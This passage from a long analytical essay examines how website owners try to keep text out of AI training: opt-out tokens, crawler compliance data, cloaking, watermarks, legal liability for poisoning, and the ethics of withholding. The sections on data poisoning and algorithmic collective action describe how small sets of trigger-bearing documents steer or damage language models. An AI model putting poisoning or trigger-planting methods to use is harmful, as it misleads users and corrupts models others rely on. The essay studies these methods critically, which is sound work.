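Allow: /press-kit/
```

Existing rules, even those that address all crawlers, don't count as this signal, so every site has to add the new lines. The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, but Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have promised to honour it by the end of 2027. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Meta has made no such promise.

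Abu-Fadel also quotes critics from the publishing side. One objects that the draft treats training as permitted unless a site opts out. Another calls the signal "window dressing", because the companies have not promised to stop buying text from other scrapers or using archives such as Common Crawl. The second objection matters more for a small owner, whose pages may reach a trainer through several intermediaries.

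Really Simple Licensing, a standard that a group of publishers and technology companies launched in 2025, lets sites set licence terms as well as allow or refuse crawling. A site adds a link in robots.txt to a file with its terms, which might include a fee for each crawl or for each answer that uses the page. The file doesn't force anyone to pay, but a company that manages the site's traffic can block crawlers without a licence.

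Other systems attach the opt-out to the work. The second part of Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* lists several, including TDM·AI and C2PA. Such a signal could remain in copies of the work, as a canary string does. But in plain text, any hidden information has to be in the text itself, where ordinary data cleaning may remove it.

#### How often do crawlers comply?

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested compliance on their university's websites, changing the robots.txt rules in controlled experiments and following 130 bots that identified themselves over 40 days. Bots were less likely to obey stricter rules, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. The researchers conclude that relying on robots.txt is risky. Bots that conceal their identity are probably no more likely to comply, so overall compliance may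 be lower than the study found.

In newer data reported by Abu-Fadel, crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests in 30 days to more than 50 publisher properties, and only 0.15% of these were for robots.txt. That low share is weak evidence that crawlers ignore the file, because a crawler can read it once and then fetch thousands of pages in compliance with it. Those requests come to about 1.5 million, or up to 1,000 a day for each property, which would be more than enough to check each property's rules if they were spread evenly. To measure compliance, someone would have to compare the pages each crawler fetched with the rules it had read.

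### Is a cloak a technological protection measure?

Both EU and American law prohibit circumventing certain technical protections, such as the encryption on a film. If a cloak counted as such a protection, a model trainer who removed it could be liable even if removing it took one line of code.

The EU's 2001 copyright directive defines a protected measure broadly, as any technology designed to prevent or restrict acts that the owner has not authorised. The measure must also be effective, and the directive's examples include encryption, scrambling "or other transformation of the work". Rewriting text, as TextCloak does, and splitting words with invisible characters both transform the work. In *Nintendo v PC Box* (2014), the Court of Justice also read the definition broadly, applying it to a system of checks shared between a games console and its games.

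However, copyright restricts acts such as copying, while a cloak still lets the trainer download the whole text and only makes the copy less useful for training. If the owner has not reserved her rights, Article 4 may also authorise the copying, leaving no unauthorised act for the cloak to prevent. An owner who hopes to rely on this law should therefore also publish an opt-out.

A court would also have to decide whether the cloak is effective. It doesn't have to be unbreakable, because then the law would have nothing to prohibit. But RegText removed only about 16% of the gain from fine-tuning on exam questions, so a trainer could reasonably argue that the cloak does not achieve its purpose.

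The EU rule applies only to people who know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that they are circumventing a protection. A trainer who deletes invisible characters from billions of pages as routine cleaning may not meet that condition. A visible notice on the page would help the owner prove that the trainer knew, though it would also show the trainer what to remove.

A paywall fits the law much better. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release on Szpunar's opinion, gives a paywall that restricts access to an article or its extraction as its example of an effective measure. Szpunar treats bypassing such a measure as one way a chatbot's use of news can become unlawful. The code of practice also commits its signatories not to circumvent effective measures, under the 2001 definition, when they crawl the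 web.

American law is less favourable to cloaks. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing a measure only if the measure effectively controls access to a work. Anyone can open and read a cloaked page, so the cloak doesn't control access. For measures that restrict copying, the Act prohibits supplying tools to defeat them but doesn't prohibit defeating them. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York rejected a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had circumvented its robots.txt files, comparing such a file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. Unlike a robots.txt file, a cloak changes what the trainer gets, but it doesn't keep the trainer out either.

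Publishers continue to bring circumvention claims. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers included such claims in a suit against Anthropic in October 2026. These claims are more likely to succeed when the publisher had put up a login page or blocked the crawler.

### Is a watermark information that a trainer may not strip?

The DMCA also protects copyright management information, which includes a work's title, author, and terms of use, as well as numbers or symbols that refer to this information. EU law similarly protects information that identifies a work or its owner, including codes that represent this information.

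A byline clearly qualifies. A random string at the foot of an article is less certain to qualify, because it identifies nothing to anyone but the owner. An owner could strengthen her case by listing the string in a public register next to her name and terms. The statistical test would still work as long as the unused marks stay secret, but the register would also give trainers a list of strings to delete.

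Other kinds of watermark fit the definition less well. Heritage Pie, the invented dessert from Argentina, doesn't refer to an author or a licence. A slight preference for certain words doesn't either, although one could argue that the pattern is a code for the owner's identity. A canary string fits better, because it conveys a condition of use.

Even when a mark qualifies, a trainer is liable under American law only if it removed the mark intentionally and knew, or had reason to know, that doing so would enable or conceal infringement. If the training was fair use, there may be no infringement to conceal. Damages for a successful claim can be large, from $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation.

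Raw Story and The Intercept each sued OpenAI, alleging that it had removed authors' names and similar information from their news articles. In 2024, a New York judge dismissed Raw Story's case because the publisher had not shown concrete harm, but another judge in the same court let part of The Intercept's case continue. The Intercept alleged that OpenAI had used programs that extract an article's main text and leave out the surrounding details. The same programs could remove a watermark in a page's footer, so the outcome of such claims matters to anyone who puts one there.

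Even without this protection, a court can consider the results of a watermark test as evidence of copying.

### Could an owner who poisons be liable for the damage?

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage someone's computer without authorisation by knowingly transmitting information or code. Damage includes impairing the integrity of data or a program. The victim can also sue, usually after losing at least $5,000 within a year. Retraining a model would cost far more than that.

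A prosecutor might argue that a poisoned page is transmitted information and that a model that writes gibberish has lost its integrity. The website's operator would reply that she published the page on her own site, and that the trainer's crawler copied it and the trainer chose to train on it. Her reply is strongest if she had told crawlers to stay away. It is weaker for someone who posts poison on someone else's website, or uploads it to a public code collection so that trainers will find it.

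Intent is likely to matter in court because the statute covers only intentional damage. A case could depend on whether the owner meant to protect her text or to sabotage the model. A novelist who uses a cloak to keep a model from learning her style has a good defence. Poison Fountain's creators have said they aim to damage AI systems, which could be evidence against them.

TextCloak is a harder case because it can leave a model worse than it was before fine-tuning. An owner who knew this would struggle to claim that she had only withheld her own contribution.

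Similar issues arise in the EU, where a 2013 directive requires member states to criminalise serious interference with computer systems and data when it is intentional and "without right". The main dispute would be whether a site owner acts without right when a crawler ignores her instructions and collects junk.

People who use the damaged model might also sue. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), an American appeals court held that a publisher was not liable to readers who became seriously ill after relying on its mushroom encyclopedia, because it had no duty to check the author's facts. That decision gives much less protection to someone who publishes a false drug dosage on purpose than to a publisher who makes an innocent mistake.

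### Who can consent for a text?

Even a clear opt-out law would not settle whose objection counts. Suppose a woman describes her brother's illness on a patient forum. She has a claim as the post's author, the forum has one as the website's operator, and her brother has one because the post reveals his medical history.

| Person | Source of the claim | What they can't control |
|---|---|---|
| The author | Copyright, unless she has transferred it | The forum's robots.txt file |
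| The forum | Its licence from users and control of the site | Her brother's privacy rights |
| Her brother | Data protection law, where it applies | The copyright and the site's settings |

A forum may have the right to sell its users' posts to an AI company, because users often grant a broad licence when they sign up. A user who objects may have no way to signal it. Academic authors are in a similar position if they have transferred their copyright to a journal. Other authors would like models to learn from their work, but the sites that host it block all crawlers.

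Technical protection can worsen such conflicts. A platform that runs TextCloak on its users' posts rewrites other people's words. Its terms may allow this, but many countries give authors a right to object to changes that harm their reputation. Invisible characters are less intrusive, but if they make a post harder to use with a screen reader, its author should still know about them.

There are also limits to what anyone can refuse, because copyright protects an author's expression, not the facts. Szpunar emphasises that publishers' rights in news don't give them a monopoly on the news itself. A method that keeps a model from learning the facts in an article therefore gives the article's owner more control than copyright does. This is a reason for courts to be cautious about punishing people who remove the protection, though it doesn't make the method unlawful.

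### How could the rules be made to work?

In March 2026, the European Parliament voted to urge new rules to protect creative works from AI training, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026). The European Commission later held a consultation on copyright, which closed on November 3, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

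**Disclosure.** The AI Act's summary of training content is meant to help owners find out whether a trainer used their work. The Commission's template asks large companies to name the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. That list may include a national newspaper but almost certainly not a personal blog. Developers object that a complete list would reveal trade secrets. One compromise would be a search service that tells owners whether a domain or document was in the data without publishing everything else.

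A court could presume that a trainer had used a work unless the trainer showed otherwise. This would help owners who can't see the training data. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a Meta-funded policy brief, counts such a presumption among the major barriers to AI development that the EU's opt-out system avoids. With watermarks, a court could limit the presumption to cases where the owner's test for the mark gives a strong result. The trainer would then have to open its records only to owners with some evidence.

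Owners could deposit their lists of possible marks with an independent auditor instead of a notary. The company would then have to give only the auditor, not every owner, access to its model's token probabilities. But with 10,000 owners, if a test is positive only when the owner's real mark ranks first, each list would need 200,000 marks to keep the expected number of false accusations against an innocent model to 0.05. A company could also pass the audit by deleting the marks before training, so audits would need a rule against that.

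Creative Commons proposes an agreed standard for opt-outs and an EU register of them. A register could cover a work wherever it appears, which robots.txt cannot do. It would need checks that people register only their own work, and trainers would still have to recognise altered copies. Technology companies are wary of a legal mandate. Writing for an industry-backed project, Wham (2026) warns in *Copyright & AI* that requiring ineffective opt-out methods would make AI development harder and more expensive, and prefers international standards. Biga also wants standardised, machine-readable reservations, so the two sides disagree less about whether a common signal is needed than about who should choose it and whether training should be allowed by default.

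Creative Commons also suggests a levy to support freely available knowledge, without giving individual owners a right to payment. This would avoid having to trace each text to each model. But it would not help a patient who wants her record left out, because it provides money and does not make her refusal binding.

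## Should data owners use these methods?

A method can be lawful and still do more harm than good, so an owner also needs moral and practical reasons to use it. The reasons differ for three acts, although one tool may perform more than one of them:

- Withholding denies a trainer some or all of what the text would have added to a model.
- Marking leaves the text's value alone but plants evidence of its use.
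- Damaging makes the model worse than if the owner had never published.

Above a gain withheld of roughly 100%, a method damages the model rather than only withholding the benefit of the text. TextCloak exceeded 100% on science questions but not on mathematics problems, so an owner may not know whether she is withholding or damaging until she has tested the method. If she knows that it usually does damage, wanting only to withhold is a poor excuse.

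### Is publishing for readers consent to training?

A simple defence of withholding has three premises:

1. Someone who publishes a text for readers agrees to their reading it, not to every use that a copy allows.
2. Training is a different use from reading. It can help to build a product that competes with the writer, or one that repeats what she wrote about her illness.
3. She owes nobody the text in the form most useful for training. She could have published it only on paper, or kept it in a drawer.

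Critics can object to the second premise that people also learn from what they read, and some go on to write competing books. A defender can answer that no human reader absorbs millions of books and then writes for millions of customers at once. That answer is good when style and sales are at stake but weak for facts, because a historian who discovers the date of a battle has no grounds to complain when others repeat it.

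The third premise is easier to defend because it doesn't require the owner to have a grievance. If she may keep her text to herself, she may also publish it in a form that suits human readers but not model training, provided that this harms nobody else. The premise doesn't cover owners who owe the public their text, such as a health agency that issues safety advice.

These premises show that an owner may try to withhold her text, whether or not the methods work. The evidence on countermeasures bears on whether trying is worth the trouble. Brunton and Nissenbaum, in *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, see some value even in a failed attempt. They defend obfuscation, which means adding misleading or ambiguous data to make surveillance harder, and count the "mere gesture" of registering refusal among its uses. For text, though, a line in robots.txt registers refusal more clearly than an invisible character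 and causes readers no trouble.

### Owners who cannot bargain or sue

Brunton and Nissenbaum's main argument is about power. In theory, people can opt out of most data collection, but they would have to give up credit, insurance and much of ordinary social life. Similarly, a freelance writer can keep her work out of training data by taking it offline, but then editors and readers won't find it.

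*POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) calls this kind of self-help "protective optimization technologies", tools that people affected by a system can use from outside, without the company's cooperation. The case for them is that a company may have no incentive to fix harm to others, and that the people harmed understand it best. Some of the paper's examples need no special software. Uber drivers, for instance, have switched off the app together to make the company raise fares.

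One of their case studies shows the drawbacks of such tools as well as the benefits. The navigation app Waze was sending drivers through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, whenever the nearby highway was slow. Kulynych and colleagues calculated which streets the town should slow down, for example with speed bumps or lower speed limits, to make the detour unattractive. In their model, Waze normally began sending cars through Leonia when highway traffic fell to about 31 miles per hour. If the town could make the chosen streets take up to 75% longer to drive, the cars would stay away until highway traffic fell to 19. But the residents' own journeys would take longer too, and the traffic would probably move to some other town.

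When a forum alters its posts to protect them, its members have to put up with any side effects, and a trainer who gets less from that forum may rely more on another one. When ExpShield protected most of the texts in a dataset, the unprotected ones became easier to guess.

Critics also doubt that such tools favour the weak. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (not the distillation paper of the same name), a review of Brunton and Nissenbaum's book on obfuscation, Neil Chilson argues that famous and powerful people have more to hide, and that well-funded groups can obfuscate on a much larger scale. But in *How to hide your digital trail in plain sight*, an interview with The Christian Science Monitor, Brunton says that people with money and the best encryption don't need obfuscation, which is a reason to expect the tools to favour the weak.

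For text, the evidence favours Chilson. A publisher can afford to train TextCloak's rewriter more easily than a patient can, and invisible characters, which are free, are the easiest alteration for a trainer to remove. Kulynych and colleagues themselves warn that in an arms race the groups with the most knowledge and resources will have the most effective tools. The argument from weakness depends heavily on the methods working for people with few resources, and so far they mostly don't. It better supports free shared tools, or organisations that act for many owners.

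### How much leverage does a group have?

Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Data Leverage*, consider what large numbers of people could do together. Technology companies need data that the public produces, so the public can put pressure on them by changing the supply. The paper describes three ways to do this:

- In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data.
- In data poisoning, they supply harmful data.
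- In conscious data contribution, they give their data to a competitor they prefer.

A small strike achieves little because models gain less from each additional piece of data. Vincent and colleagues cite an estimate that data from about 20% of a system's users could bring a competitor to around 80% of the best possible performance. By the same reasoning, a company could lose 80% of its contributors and still perform about 80% as well. Writers have even less leverage. In a corpus of ten trillion words, 10,000 authors with a million words each would supply 0.1%, and a trainer would hardly notice if they all withdrew.

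Diminishing returns also make conscious contribution attractive, since a modest amount of good text can help a small developer a lot. Authors who object to one company's conduct could license their work cheaply to a rival that asks permission. They wouldn't have to alter the text, but the rival would still need money and customers before the first company had reason to worry.

#### Fewer than 125 résumés

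A small group can do much more if it wants to steer a model rather than starve it. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, study a collective that supplies a share α of a classifier's training data. Its members add the same signal to their texts and give them a chosen label. If the classifier makes the best possible use of its data, the share S of texts with the signal that later receive this label is at least

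$$S(\alpha)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi$$

Here ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal. Δ measures how strongly ordinary data favours some other label for such texts, and is 1 at worst. If Δ is 1 and one ordinary text in 10,000 contains the signal, a collective with 0.1% of the data succeeds at least 90% of the time. If one in 100 contains it, the collective needs about 9% of the data for the same guarantee. The rarity of the signal therefore matters more than the size of the group. This fits the finding of Souly and colleagues that 250 documents with an unusual trigger were enough in models of very different sizes.

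Hardt and colleagues tested this on résumés from a website for freelancers. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on 25,000 résumés to predict up to ten skills for each person. The members of the collective put an unusual dash after every 20 words in their résumés. When they could also change the labels, fewer than 125 altered résumés gave them consistent control over the predictions for any résumé with the dash.

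Most writers can't choose the labels that a trainer gives their texts. When the collective changed only the text, about 10% of the people with a given skill (1% to 5% of the whole dataset) had to take part for the model to include that skill among its predictions for résumés with the dash. Even then, the model didn't reliably rank the skill first.

This result is good evidence that a small group can influence a model, but it doesn't show that a small group can withhold its data, because the method doesn't stop the model from learning from the résumés. The freelancers gain because they can put the dash in their own résumés later and get a better classification. It is harder to see what a group of novelists could train a model to do that would protect their novels.

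#### Why join?

Groups also have to persuade people to take part. Hardt and colleagues adapt a standard model from economics in which joining costs each member c, members receive the full benefit S, and outsiders receive a share γ of it for nothing. Joining is worthwhile for a self-interested person only if

$$S(\alpha)>\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

If c is 0.1 and outsiders get half the benefit, S must exceed 0.2. If they get 95% of the benefit, S must exceed 2, which is impossible because S can't be more than 1.

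This problem hardly affects a woman who protects her own diary, because a stranger gains nothing from her effort, but it is a serious obstacle for a campaign to make AI companies pay all writers. The organisers could make joining very easy, or negotiate licence fees that only members receive. Either way, they also need to convince AI companies that the withheld text is valuable, and protection that a trainer can remove in minutes won't do that.

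### False security and misplaced duties

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that trust in a protection tool can lead people to post private things. This is a concern only because the methods often fail, and it applies mainly to platforms and toolmakers that promise too much. If a forum labels posts "protected from AI", people may post confessions that a plain warning would have prevented. Marking carries less of this risk, since a watermark is unlikely to encourage people to reveal secrets.

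Another objection would apply even if protection were perfect:

1. Trainers create the risk, and they can reduce it far more cheaply than owners can. One developer can obey an opt-out for millions of pages, whereas each owner would have to alter every text.
2. Those who create a risk for others should bear the cost of preventing it.
3. If protection becomes normal, trainers may treat unprotected text as text whose owner doesn't mind.

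The first two premises show that owners shouldn't have to protect their text, but not that protecting it would be wrong. People lock their doors even though burglars are at fault for burglary. Kulynych and colleagues add that resistance can expose a company's conduct, because a company that works to defeat the tool reveals how much it wants control.

The third premise is more worrying and becomes more plausible as the methods improve. If a cheap and reliable tool existed, a government could tell a writer whose work ended up in a model that she should have used the tool. Groups that promote such tools can guard against this by stating publicly that leaving text unprotected does not give anyone permission to train on it.

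### What hidden text costs readers, archives and researchers

An alteration protects text only if it survives until training, but many of its drawbacks remain even if trainers remove it. For example, if a screen reader announces every zero-width space, blind readers will hear those announcements even when every trainer deletes the characters and the author gets no protection.

A library may archive the altered version of a web page, and that copy may outlast the original. A historian who searches the archive for a name may miss it because an invisible character splits it. The historian may also quote a sentence that TextCloak wrote and attribute it to the author. An invented fact such as Heritage Pie could mislead people long after everyone has forgotten why it was added.

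Altering text would also harm researchers who analyse large collections of it. In the EU, owners can't opt out of scientific text mining, but an alteration affects universities as well as chatbot companies. An owner can reduce this harm by depositing a clean copy with a library, which gives it to researchers on request. The library has to control access, because the protection would be pointless if anyone could download the clean copy.

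Chilson discusses two further objections to obfuscation, dishonesty and waste. Dishonesty is a concern with invented facts, which may deceive anyone who comes across them, but not with invisible characters. On waste, he criticises people who flood search engines with fake queries, arguing that the owner of a resource should normally decide what counts as a good use of it. That principle partly favours website operators who set crawler traps, because the unwelcome crawlers are using their servers.

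### May an owner damage a model?

Three researchers at Monash University make a political case for data poisoning in Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026). They argue that breaking the law can be justified when legal practices cause serious injustice, citing the philosopher John Rawls, who saw civil disobedience as a stabilising force in a constitutional system. They suggest poisoning might qualify as civil disobedience if companies violate people's rights to privacy, copyright and safe work with the state's approval. They also place it in a long tradition of sabotage by workers, including hotel staff who put salt in the sugar bowls.

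*Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), which describes a way to disguise an author's style with lookalike letters, also presents poisoning as a response to unequal data ownership and privacy violations. But it disclaims vigilantism and says it is arguing for a state of mind.

The comparison with civil disobedience has two weaknesses. Rawls thought of civil disobedience as a public appeal to other citizens' sense of justice, while most poison works only if nobody notices it. Poisoning may also hurt people who have done nothing wrong, such as someone who asks a damaged chatbot about a medicine and may not realize the answer is false. The Monash researchers acknowledge that people trust AI systems too much, and that poisoning could therefore add to the harms it is meant to resist. Vincent and colleagues give examples of systems whose failure would hurt bystanders, including tools that improve accessibility,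 block hate speech or support medical decisions.

Poisoning has to work to deter a company, and poison that works can also endanger users. An owner who argues that a few poisoned documents do no measurable harm to a large model therefore can't also claim that they put pressure on the company. A credible threat of poisoning could in principle deter a company without hurting anyone, but an owner who never carries it out may find it hard to stay credible.

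Some poisoning is meant to help the people a model treats badly. In a simulation with German loan data, Kulynych and colleagues added ten carefully chosen loans, all repaid, to a bank's 800 training examples. The bank's model then wrongly refused nine fewer applicants with little money in their accounts. This aim is easier to defend than sabotage, but the model also approved more people who couldn't repay, so somebody else still bears part of the cost.

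*Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), a study of how poisoned datasets could mislead AI systems that do research, sets a sensible standard for experiments. The researchers kept the poisoned data off the public internet and behind a password because they thought this was the only ethical way to run a realistic test. An owner who puts false statements on an open website takes a risk that the researchers avoided.

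### Writers who want models to learn from them

Some writers want language models to learn from their text. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *You Should Write More Online* that people who stop publishing are erasing their facts, values and preferences from future models. He would pay to have his website in training data, and he uploads code with detailed explanations so that models will become more useful to him.

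The economist Tyler Cowen gives similar reasons in *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*. He says he uses language models at least ten times as much as Google, and expects many other people will too. A writer who persuades a model even slightly could therefore influence all of these people. He also thinks models offer most writers their best chance of being remembered, since even famous authors are usually forgotten. More speculatively, he suggests models may favour writers who have been kind to them.

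Some people who understand the idea of writing for AIs have reservations about it. Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs* distinguishes three aims: teaching models what you know, persuading them of what you believe, and helping them to imitate you later. It accepts that writing for AIs could in theory be one of the most influential things a writer does, but describes feeling muddled and sometimes "creeped out" by it. Goedecke's *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans* points out that it is counterproductive for people who write for money, because customers may accept the chatbot's version instead.

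The case for letting models learn from one's writing depends on a single writer making a difference. That is likely only if she writes about something obscure, where she may be one of a few sources, as *The Bots Are Reading Along* observes.

This matters for groups as well as individuals. Chilson uses the term "data deserts" for populations that contribute little data and may therefore miss the benefits of its use, and imagines an entire ethnic group obscuring its census answers. If speakers of a small language all protected their writing, chatbots might serve them badly, or describe them only in outsiders' words. The problem gets worse the better the protection works, because a model that could still learn from the writing would represent the group, though without its agreement.

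A platform should ask its members before deciding whether to protect their posts, because applying one choice to everyone would go against the wishes of either the users who share Cowen's hopes or those who object to training.

### Four cases

The arguments carry different weight for different owners.

| Owner | Can it bargain or sue? | Main worry about training | Who loses if models don't learn the text? |
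|---|---|---|---|
| Patient forum | Rarely | Exposure of members | Others with the same illness |
| Novelist | Mostly through a group | Imitation and lost sales | Hardly anyone |
| Newspaper that sells licences | Yes | Unpaid use | People who ask about the news |
| Publisher of a medical guideline | Often | Wrong or outdated advice | Patients |

#### A patient forum

Suppose 300 people with a rare disease discuss their symptoms and treatment on a small public website. They have a strong claim to privacy and no bargaining power, so the arguments for withholding apply fully to them. The objection about false security applies equally, because ExpShield would protect the wording of a post but might not protect the diagnosis, and a member who trusted it could reveal more than before. A login page keeps out ordinary crawlers without altering the text, although a determined person could still join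 and copy the posts.

Closing the forum could deprive models of information about what living with the disease is like, because its members may be almost the only people who describe it. Members who want models to have this information could write accounts for a public page, leaving out anything that identifies them or others. A hidden mark in the private area's text could help show that someone had copied the text, provided that screen readers don't read the mark aloud. Poisoning would be indefensible here because a false statement about a drug could reach other patients directly.

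#### A novelist

Novelists perhaps have the clearest moral right to withhold their work from training. Their work is invented, so the public can hardly claim to need facts from it, and few people would be worse off if a chatbot couldn't imitate it. Some writers do hope to benefit from AI, and The Common Reader's *Is writing for AI the future of writing* suggests that a future model might search every library and rediscover forgotten novels. But a model could find and recommend a novel by reading it on request, without having trained on it.

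These methods have practical problems for an author who wants to protect her book. TextCloak would replace her sentences, invisible characters are easy to delete, and neither method affects a pirated scan of the printed book. She can still limit what she posts online to sample chapters, publish an opt-out from AI training, and join a group that negotiates for authors.

Fan-fiction writers have gone further, according to *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who resist generative AI. Some have removed their stories from public view, and others have written sexually explicit ones to spoil the training data. An explicit story doesn't deceive the people who choose to read it. If a trainer's filters remove the story, the poisoning becomes a data strike, with the same effect as withholding the work, as Vincent and colleagues note of any poison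 that a company detects. A writer who only wanted to keep her work out of the model has then succeeded. Hiding documents that make a model malfunction is harder to justify, since they would hurt the model's users without removing her work from it.

#### A newspaper that sells licences

A newspaper with lawyers and paying customers can't claim to have no other means, but it has a good commercial reason to withhold its articles, because a company that can take them for nothing won't pay for them. It could publish altered text on its website and sell clean copies. This resembles a suggestion by Vincent and colleagues that a group could poison some of its data and offer the "antidote" in return for concessions. If the alteration only keeps models from learning the articles, the arrangement is a kind of paywall. If the alteration damages the model, the newspaper is charging for relief from harm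 it caused, and people who never visited its website may suffer in the meantime.

The plan works only if the protection lasts longer than the news stays valuable. Even then, it changes the text, while subscribers have paid for the journalists' own words and libraries need an accurate record of what the newspaper published. A real paywall avoids both problems because it leaves the text as written.

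Marking suits the newspaper better. The newspaper can mark each licensee's copy differently to trace leaks, and it has enough articles to repeat a mark many times and enough money to test for it. It shouldn't use invented events as marks, because a reader who finds one has reason to doubt its other reporting.

If models can't learn from the newspaper, less careful outlets may willingly supply text in its place. That gives the newspaper bargaining power, but it is also a reason to reach an agreement rather than withhold its text indefinitely.

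#### A medical guideline

Suppose a medical society publishes advice on treating asthma, and many patients will ask a chatbot instead of reading it. The society exists to spread this advice, so it can't easily claim that it owes the text to nobody. If it withholds the text from models, the chatbot may answer from an old edition or an anonymous post, and patients who took nothing from the society will suffer. In this case, the reasons Gwern and Cowen give for writing for models come close to establishing a duty to share the text.

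One good argument for withholding even so is that a model that learned last year's dose may keep repeating it after the society has changed the recommendation. The society might therefore prefer chatbots to look up the current edition each time instead of answering from memory. In principle, unlearnable text would suit this purpose, because a model could still read it in a prompt. But a chatbot doesn't always search before it answers, and keeping the new edition out of training wouldn't remove the old one from the model's weights. TextCloak's rewriting would also be dangerous in a document where one changed word could alter a dose.

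The society would do better to publish the guideline openly in clean text, with a date and edition number beside each recommendation, and to keep the current edition at a stable address. If it needs income, it can charge developers for support or early notice of changes while keeping the advice free. The edition numbers can also help it tell which version a chatbot is repeating, without a hidden mark.
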